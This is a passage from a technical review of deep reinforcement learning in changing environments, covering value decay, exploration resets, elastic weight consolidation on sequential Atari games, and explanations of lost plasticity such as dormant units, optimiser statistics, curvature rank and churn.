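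Störck and colleagues also ran every task without drift, and value decay still outperformed the base algorithm on all of them except ChooseBox, where the two were equal. In an earlier version of the paper, plain DQN deteriorated on MountainCar even with a constant engine. The researchers suspected that the buffer had filled with similar experiences, leaving the network free to assign arbitrary values elsewhere. Much of the gain may therefore come from fixing an instability that DQN has even without drift. Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain, because in the earlier version value decay also outperformed DQNs that made two to five times as many updates.

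PPO's good results measure adaptation to new rules. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that off-policy agents forget earlier tasks less than on-policy ones such as PPO because they use replay, although replay only delayed and slowed forgetting in SAC. A test under the old rules might therefore rank the methods differently.

### Whether decayed exploration is to blame

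DQN usually takes a smaller share of random actions after early training, and Störck and colleagues note that this makes the agent less adaptable when it has to explore again. On MountainCar, the share had dropped to 7% by step 200,000. By then the engine had lost, on average, only about 6% of its force, and it would lose another 19%.

The resets described earlier, which restarted exploration along with the weights, helped on Cart-pole and the lander but not on MountainCar. There, exploration declined again over 10,000 steps, or only 50 failed episodes, and random pushes rarely build up the swing the car needs.

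Steinparz and colleagues restarted exploration without resetting the weights. Their agent collected green items for +1 and avoided red ones at −1, until the two rewards swapped after a million steps. By default, the share of random actions fell to 5% within the first 200,000 steps and stayed there. DQN recovered from the swap when the researchers repeated the exploration schedule at the change and cut the replay buffer from a million transitions to 100,000 or 5,000. Sampling actions with probabilities based on their Q-values did not help, because the Q-values were so close together that the agent acted almost entirely at random.

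When Steinparz and colleagues gave PPO a bonus for acting more randomly, it recovered better from changed observations but not from changed rewards. After a reward swap, the agent can still collect items and only has to learn which ones to collect. A curiosity bonus that directed the agent towards unexpected rewards did help after abrupt swaps.

A tabular agent has no shared weights and, in its basic form, no replay buffer, so it can show whether poor exploration is enough to block adaptation. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026), a goal moved between opposite corners of a 9 by 9 grid every 300 episodes. An ordinary tabular agent, whose exploration decayed only once, took 256 episodes to converge after the first move and failed to converge after the next two. A second agent, which reset its exploration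 to the maximum whenever a statistical test detected a change in its rewards, converged after 136, 175 and 168 episodes. The second agent also used a higher learning rate when its TD errors were large, so the experiment does not isolate exploration, but it does rule out interference as the cause of the ordinary agent's failure.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, come closer to isolating exploration by changing only one setting, the weight that an algorithm gives to random behaviour. Their theory models the cost of each step as

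$$C_1\,\frac{\xi}{\lambda} + C_2\,\lambda,$$

where $\xi$ is the amount of drift and $\lambda$ is the strength of exploration. Too little exploration makes the agent slow to follow a change, and too much wastes reward. The cost is lowest at $\lambda = \sqrt{C_1\xi/C_2}$, so four times as much drift calls for twice as much exploration. In practice, the method infers the drift from large TD errors.

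They tested the method on several algorithms, including soft Q-learning, a relative of DQN that rewards randomness. Under gradual drift in simulated robots, soft Q-learning lost 2% of its performance with the method and 34% without it. The method hardly changed performance when there was no drift, so its benefit was specific to the changing environment. But the same weight also enters soft Q-learning's training targets, so the method changed its value estimates as well as its exploration. In PPO, the method changed only the bonus for randomness, and recovery from abrupt changes took 8.4% of training instead of 12.1%.

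Value decay may work partly by encouraging exploration, depending on the baseline toward which values decay. On MountainCar, a baseline of 0 is higher than any correct value, so neglected states gradually look better and the agent has more reason to return to them. On Cart-pole, which gives a point for every step, 0 is lower than any correct value, so neglected states look worse. In the earlier version, SAC learned a MountainCar task with continuous actions only when it used value decay. Störck and colleagues found no benefit from value decay when they used a better form of random exploration.

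None of these experiments establishes that decayed exploration caused DQN's failure on the weakening car. Decayed exploration can slow adaptation, but the inflated values are a separate problem, and another burst of random actions did not improve the result.

### States that are hard to sample and rules that return

Value decay requires random states that resemble real ones. For MountainCar, the agent can draw a position and a velocity from their known ranges. ChooseBox has 2,016 arrangements of the agent and the boxes, and Störck and colleagues used the environment's own code to generate them. Neither approach works for most video games, where random pixels almost never form a real screen. High-dimensional states are also difficult. On a simulated four-legged robot in the earlier version, value decay sped up early learning but ended up worse than plain SAC, though this test used only two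 seeds.

A second limitation is that value decay treats all sampled states alike, so it erodes accurate values along with outdated ones. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues make a similar objection to restarting an agent, which erases everything it has learned. They propose partial and selective restarts instead.

Erasing old values also hurts the agent if the old rules come back. The ChooseBox experiment used a higher forgetting rate than MountainCar and refreshed its target network every 20 steps, so a value in an unvisited state could move halfway to the baseline, which was 5 in this task, within about 900 steps. The boxes returned to their old roles after 500,000 steps. In the grid experiment, the second table agent kept its old values and ended with high Q-values around both corners, while the ordinary agent had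 them only around the latest goal. But the high values around the other corner are wrong until the goal moves back, and the agent cannot know in advance whether it will.

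## Atari games played in sequence: forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

Switching an agent from one Atari game to another changes the images, the effects of its actions and the rewards at once. Because the screen shows which game is being played, the same input does not need different Q-values in different games, as it did with the two landing pads, so one network could in principle play them all. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained a DQN on games in turn and looked for a way to keep its earlier skills. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had agents return to the same games several times and found that the agents became worse at learning them.

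### Protecting the weights that earlier games need

Kirkpatrick and colleagues called their method elastic weight consolidation (EWC). When training on one task ends, the method records the weights $\theta^{\text{old}}$ and estimates how important each one is to that task. During the next task, the network minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

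where $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the important ones. $F_i$ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum of the old loss it equals the loss's second derivative, so a weight counts as important if a small change to it would raise the old loss steeply.

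The example of states A and B shows why the importances matter. Suppose the old task involved only state B, with features $(1,0,1)$ and value 4, and the new task is to learn that A, with features $(1,1,0)$, is worth 0. In a linear model, a weight's importance is proportional to its squared feature, so we can set the three importances to 1, 0 and 1. The second weight can then move freely, and EWC changes the weights from $(2,2,2)$ to $(2,-2,2)$, which gives A its new value of 0 and leaves B at 4. A penalty that treats all weights alike, with $\lambda = 4$, stops at $(1,1,2)$, where A is still at 2 and B has dropped to 3. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that a uniform penalty also reduced forgetting in a network that classified handwritten digits, but left it unable to learn the next task properly.

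EWC is less suitable when the old task has changed. If the old task had included both states, the importances would be 1, ½ and ½, and with $\lambda = 2$ the weights would settle at $(1,0,2)$. The value of A would then be 1 and that of B would be 3, because the penalty also pulls A toward its outdated value.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew sets of ten games from 19 that DQN can play at human level. The agent trained on the ten games in random order, sometimes returning to an earlier one. At regular intervals, they measured forgetting by testing it on all ten games without letting it train. Each game's score was 0 for random play and capped at 1 for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without the EWC penalty, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned to play several, though its total was lower than that of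 ten separate DQNs.

Besides the penalty, the agent benefited from a network with about four times as many weights as a standard DQN, a few of them specific to each game. It also kept a separate replay buffer for each game and used a program to recognise which game it was playing. Giving it the true game label instead improved the scores only modestly.

EWC's importance estimates may explain part of the gap to ten separate DQNs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly spared the weights estimated to be important did less harm than noise spread evenly. But noise confined to changes that, according to the estimates, should not have affected the output did as much harm as the first kind. EWC was therefore leaving free some weights that were still needed for the game.

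Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC paper's results on digit classification in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

### Rainbow on a loop of five games

Abbas and colleagues trained Rainbow, the extended DQN from the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, on five games in a fixed cycle. The agent played each game for 20 million frames and then moved to the next, keeping its weights and replay buffer. The buffer held a million frames, and the agent played 80 million between visits to a game, so no data from the previous visit was left when it returned.

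Rainbow played reasonably well on its first visit to each game. In most games, it learned more slowly on each later visit and usually ended with a lower score, until in some cases it no longer improved at all. The results average five runs, because the experiments took more than a month and more repetitions were impractical. Abbas and colleagues therefore present them as a demonstration that such failures can happen, not proof that they always will.

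They compared Rainbow with an idealised "reset agent" that starts afresh at every switch. They estimated this agent's performance without running it, by recording a new Rainbow's learning curve on its first visit to a game and repeating that curve for every later visit. The comparison therefore leaves out variation between restarts. It rules out harder tasks as the reason for the decline, because the game is the same at every visit and a fresh network could still learn it.

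The decline also appeared with ten games and with visits of 10 million or 50 million frames, though it was milder with the shorter visits. An ordinary DQN declined in the same way on ten games, with visits of 20 million or 50 million frames.

### Modes of a single game

Many Atari games have modes that change the rules but keep most of the images, so switching modes is closer to the drift in the earlier experiments than switching games is. Abbas and colleagues cycled Rainbow through the modes of three games, again with 20 million frames per visit.

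In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the agent did worse each time it returned to the same mode. The largest losses were in four of the ten modes. Abbas and colleagues link these losses to extra controls, such as catching the ball or steering it after a bounce, which change the game's dynamics the most. In Freeway, the agent relearned each mode faster on later visits and exceeded its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept playing well in all but one mode.

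Changed rules do not always damage the ability to learn, and the Freeway results suggest that learning one task can even help with related ones. Abbas and colleagues think the similarity between tasks matters but say it is hard to judge in advance.

### Inactive units, small gradients and small weight changes

To see what had changed inside the network, Abbas and colleagues examined Rainbow halfway through each visit to Alien in the ten-game cycle. They compared it with an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames.

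By the tenth visit, the cycling agent's weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, compared with 75% for the agent that played only Alien. The cycling agent's gradients had shrunk almost to zero even though its loss had grown large, so the small weight changes did not mean that the network had little left to learn.

A large error can produce a small gradient when most hidden units output 0. Rainbow's hidden units use the ReLU function, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In the two layers after the image-processing part of the network, fewer than 1% of the units still gave a non-zero output. A unit that outputs 0 passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so training cannot change them.

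The earlier formula for the dot product of two gradients gives an idea of the size of the effect. The dot product of a state's gradient with itself determines how far an update moves that state's value. An inactive ReLU unit adds nothing to either sum in the formula, because its output and slope are both zero. If every active unit contributes equally, a fall from 50% active units to 1% makes an update with the same TD error move the state's value 50 times less.

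Some remedies for interference also keep most units inactive, but different units are active for different inputs, so every unit can still learn from some of the data. In Rainbow, hardly any units responded to the game it was playing.

Abbas and colleagues then replaced ReLU with concatenated ReLU (CReLU), which applies ReLU to both the input and its negative:

$$\text{CReLU}(x) = [\text{ReLU}(x),\ \text{ReLU}(-x)].$$

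CReLU applies ReLU to both an input and its negative. An input of −2 gives the outputs 0 and 2, so one of the two outputs is active unless the input is 0. With CReLU, Rainbow matched or exceeded the reset agent in all five games and maintained or improved its scores in all ten Breakout modes. Its weights kept changing, and about half of its activations stayed above zero.

CReLU doubles a layer's outputs, which doubles the weights in the next layer, so the larger network could have explained the gain. Abbas and colleagues therefore tested a version with about half as many weights per layer as the original. It scored lower than the larger version but also kept its ability to learn. CReLU and ReLU did about equally well when an agent learned one game from scratch, so CReLU's advantage was specific to the changing games.

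### Forgetting and lost plasticity in the same scores

The researchers recorded scores only while the agent was training. Unlike Kirkpatrick and colleagues, they never tested the agent on an old game with its weights frozen, so low scores on a second visit could reflect forgetting, a weaker ability to learn, or both.

Abbas and colleagues report that the CReLU agent had forgotten each game by the time it returned to it, but relearned the game as well as on the first visit. Forgetting alone therefore cannot account for the ReLU agent's decline. Forgetting still hurt the CReLU agent's performance. A Rainbow agent that played a single game for 200 million frames without interruption moved further ahead of the CReLU agent with each visit, except in Atlantis and Boxing, which an agent can learn to play well in one visit.

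Supervised learning allows a cleaner test because the network's choices do not affect its training data. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) used thousands of image-classification tasks for this reason and still found severe loss of plasticity. Its remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly reinitialises a tiny fraction of the least useful units.

### Whether inactive units are the general cause

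Units can be nearly but not completely inactive, so *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software benchmark for research on plasticity, measures each unit's activity relative to its layer. A unit's score is its average absolute activation divided by the average for its layer, and a unit is dormant if its score is below a chosen threshold. For example, a unit that averages 0.1 in a layer that averages 2 has a score of 0.05.

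Dormant units cannot be the only cause. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) trained networks to memorise the labels of 1,280 images of digits, then repeatedly shuffled the labels and trained the networks again. Each task was equally hard, but networks with ReLU units gradually lost the ability to memorise the labels. So did networks with leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through for negative inputs. In the leaky networks the weight updates grew larger over time, so the loss can also occur without small weight changes.

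They also ruled out a third explanation, that the network's features become too alike. When they added a penalty that kept the features diverse, the error still rose from task to task.

### Optimiser statistics from an earlier objective

Most DQNs train with an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. Adam, a common choice, updates each weight $\theta$ with gradient $g$ as follows, apart from a correction for its first steps:

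$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

If the gradient stays constant, the ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ has size 1 and each step has size $\alpha$. After a sudden change, $v$ still reflects the old gradients for thousands of updates. If the gradient jumps from 0.01 to 1 when the rules change, the steps are about 6.6 times their normal size twelve updates later, which could overwrite much of what the network has learned. If the gradient instead falls from 1 to 0.01, the steps shrink to about 1% of their normal size within a hundred updates and take about 8,100 updates to return to half of it.

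Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, point out that a DQN faces such changes even in a fixed game, because each refresh of the target network changes the loss. In Rainbow, they measured how closely the direction of $m$, the stored average of past gradients, matched that of the current gradient, with 1 meaning identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. The measure averaged 0.389 over 12 Atari games just before a refresh and −0.002 just after.

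Their remedy is to reset both averages, $m$ and $v$, to zero at every refresh. This improved Rainbow at every refresh interval tested except one update, and it raised the mean and median scores on the full set of 55 games. It also helped an ordinary DQN. Resetting $v$ alone gave much of the benefit but resetting $m$ alone did not, as expected from their rates of decay.

Because these games never changed, the study shows that stale optimiser statistics slow a DQN's learning in general, but it does not show that they cause the widening decline that Abbas and colleagues found. Stale statistics also cannot fully explain the drops right after a change, since Pusch and colleagues saw those drops whether or not they reset the optimiser.

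Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, then disabled a leg, changed the floor or moved the goal. The robot had to adapt while learning only from its latest step, without a replay buffer. They found that the choice between Adam and optimisers that limit the size of each update contributed a great deal to stability. Continual backpropagation and normalising each layer's activations could speed up recovery. The robot faced only one change per run, so the experiment tests adaptation, not decline over many changes. Unlike DQN, its algorithm also trained a policy directly.

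### Large and shifting targets

*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) lists target network refreshes among the sources of change that a value-learning agent has to cope with. To protect the ability to learn, it proposes a penalty that pulls the weights towards their random starting values. Störck and colleagues tested this kind of penalty under the label "initial weights". EWC uses a similar penalty to protect memory, but pulls the weights towards the values learned on the previous task.

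Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a class of such "regenerative" methods worked consistently for agents that train only on fresh experience, in tasks from gridworlds to Montezuma's Revenge. Several other remedies from supervised learning and off-policy agents failed for these agents, and some did worse than no remedy.

The size of the targets may matter as well as their movement. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Lyle and colleagues that training on targets with a large constant offset causes especially severe loss of plasticity. A DQN can produce such targets by itself, as Störck and colleagues found on the mountain car, but they did not test whether those networks had also lost the ability to learn.

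Bordne and Biedenkapp studied random noise, which makes learning harder but leaves the rules fixed. They trained SAC on three simulated robots and added noise to the observations or the actions. To measure plasticity, they took a copy of the network, added a random offset to its prediction for each input, and trained the copy briefly to fit the result. The measure is

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}},$$

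the share of the error that this training removes. A network that can still learn quickly scores near 1. Because every network starts from its own predictions, the test does not depend on how outdated those predictions are. A test like this would have shown directly how much of Rainbow's decline was lost plasticity.

On a running four-legged robot, noise in the observations sped up the loss of plasticity, and most agents that failed to learn had lost almost all of it. The pattern was weaker on a walking humanoid. On the easiest task, a two-legged runner, noise kept the networks more plastic, perhaps because it stopped them from settling too early on simple behaviour. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and it helped more as observation noise increased.

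The worst failures came instead from SAC's Q-values diverging on the four-legged robot with the strongest observation noise, after which training did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in noisy environments, keeping Q-values stable matters more than preventing the network from fitting its early data too closely.

### Fewer directions in which to learn

Lewandowski and colleagues offer an explanation that fits all of their counterexamples, based on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. The Hessian's rank is the number of independent directions in weight space along which the loss curves. In practice, they count the directions needed to account for 99% of the total curvature. The count is 4 if four directions have curvatures of 10, 10, 10 and 10, but 1 if the curvatures are 100, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

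In continual learning tasks built from three image datasets, this count, measured at the start of a new task, fell whenever the networks lost plasticity. Penalties that preserved plasticity also preserved curvature.

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) helps explain why fewer directions would slow learning. If a network behaves like a linear model around its current weights, each step of gradient descent multiplies the list of prediction errors by $I - \eta G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the table of gradient dot products, called the neural tangent kernel. Errors shrink quickly along directions where $G$ is large and hardly at all where it is close to zero.

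For states A and B, the table is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This table has strength 3 for errors that both states share and strength 1 for errors that differ between them. When the reward at A falls from 4 to 0, each step of joint training with a learning rate of 0.25 multiplies the shared part of the error by 0.25 and the differing part by 0.75, so both soon shrink to nearly zero.

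If earlier training has made the features of the two states almost identical, with a dot product of 1.98, the strengths become 3.98 and 0.02, and each step removes only 0.5% of the differing part. After a hundred steps, A still has a value of 1.21 and B has dropped to 2.79, below the 3 that the agent expects for "stay". The network has the right data for both states but can no longer learn to tell them apart quickly enough.

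A new network rarely starts in this condition. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) notes that random initial weights give a sufficiently large network a full-rank kernel, but a network that has already been trained has no such guarantee.

A high rank does not guarantee that a network can learn, however. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) construct a network with rank $n-2$ on $n$ inputs, or 98 on 100 inputs. The next task requires different outputs for two inputs that the network represents identically, and gradient descent makes no progress. A wide enough random network would learn the same task almost completely in one step. They designed the example to make a point about measurement, and real networks will seldom fail in such a clear-cut way. The example still applies to drift, because a reward that changes at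 only one of two similar states requires the network to separate those states.

Resetting dormant units does not always preserve the rank either. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), a version of PPO that resets dormant units kept their share near zero, but its kernel still lost rank in a gridworld, and in Cart-pole and Acrobot tasks with reversed actions.

### Churn

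The kernel also determines interference, so an agent with nearly parallel gradients should suffer from both problems. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) connects the two. As agents moved through a series of tasks, the rank of the kernel fell, the gradients of different states became more alike, and churn (changes in outputs outside the training batch) increased.

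In the example above, one step on A alone originally moved B by half as much as A. With the nearly identical features, it moves B by 99% as much. A network with such features learns differences slowly and quickly loses the ones it has learned.

Their remedy, C-CHAIN, adds a term to the loss that keeps the outputs for a second batch close to what they were before the update. This weakens the dot products between different states and adjusts the size of the updates. Across 24 series of tasks, including Atari-like games and simulated robots, it improved performance and beat related methods in most. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* targets the same two symptoms by mixing each trained layer with a fixed pathway that has no trainable weights.

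C-CHAIN reduces churn and improves learning, which is stronger evidence that churn harms learning than a correlation would be. But it also changes the size of the updates, which could help for other reasons, and Tang and colleagues write that the true causes of plasticity loss remain largely unknown. Holding other outputs steady could also delay useful generalisation after the environment changes, for instance if the reward had dropped at both A and B.

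### Gradual change

Nearly all of this evidence comes from abrupt switches between tasks. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, varied the abruptness and kept the tasks the same. In one test, a network had to learn new random labels for the same set of images in each task. In the gradual version, the targets shifted slowly from the old labels to a uniform distribution over all classes, then to the new labels. When the old and new tasks did not correspond this directly, they replaced the old examples with new ones a few at a time. On four image and text benchmarks, networks kept their ability to learn much longer when the changes were gradual.

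Their explanation is that a network's weights sit near the bottom of a valley in the loss. A sudden change of task replaces the landscape, and the weights may end up in a poor valley. A small change moves the valley only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it to its new lowest point. They prove this for small linear distortions of a smooth loss, provided the weights start close enough to its minimum.

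A replay buffer similarly makes an abrupt change gradual, since the share of new transitions in its batches rises steadily from zero. For Rainbow on the Atari cycle, the buffer mixed old and new transitions for only the first million frames (5%) of each visit, which did not prevent the decline. A much larger buffer might do more, but the agent would train on old data for longer.

Liu and Mou's networks learned from fixed labels, whereas a DQN computes its own targets. In the mountain car task, the DQN's values became inflated even though the engine weakened very slowly. Gradual change alone therefore does not protect a network whose errors feed into its own targets.
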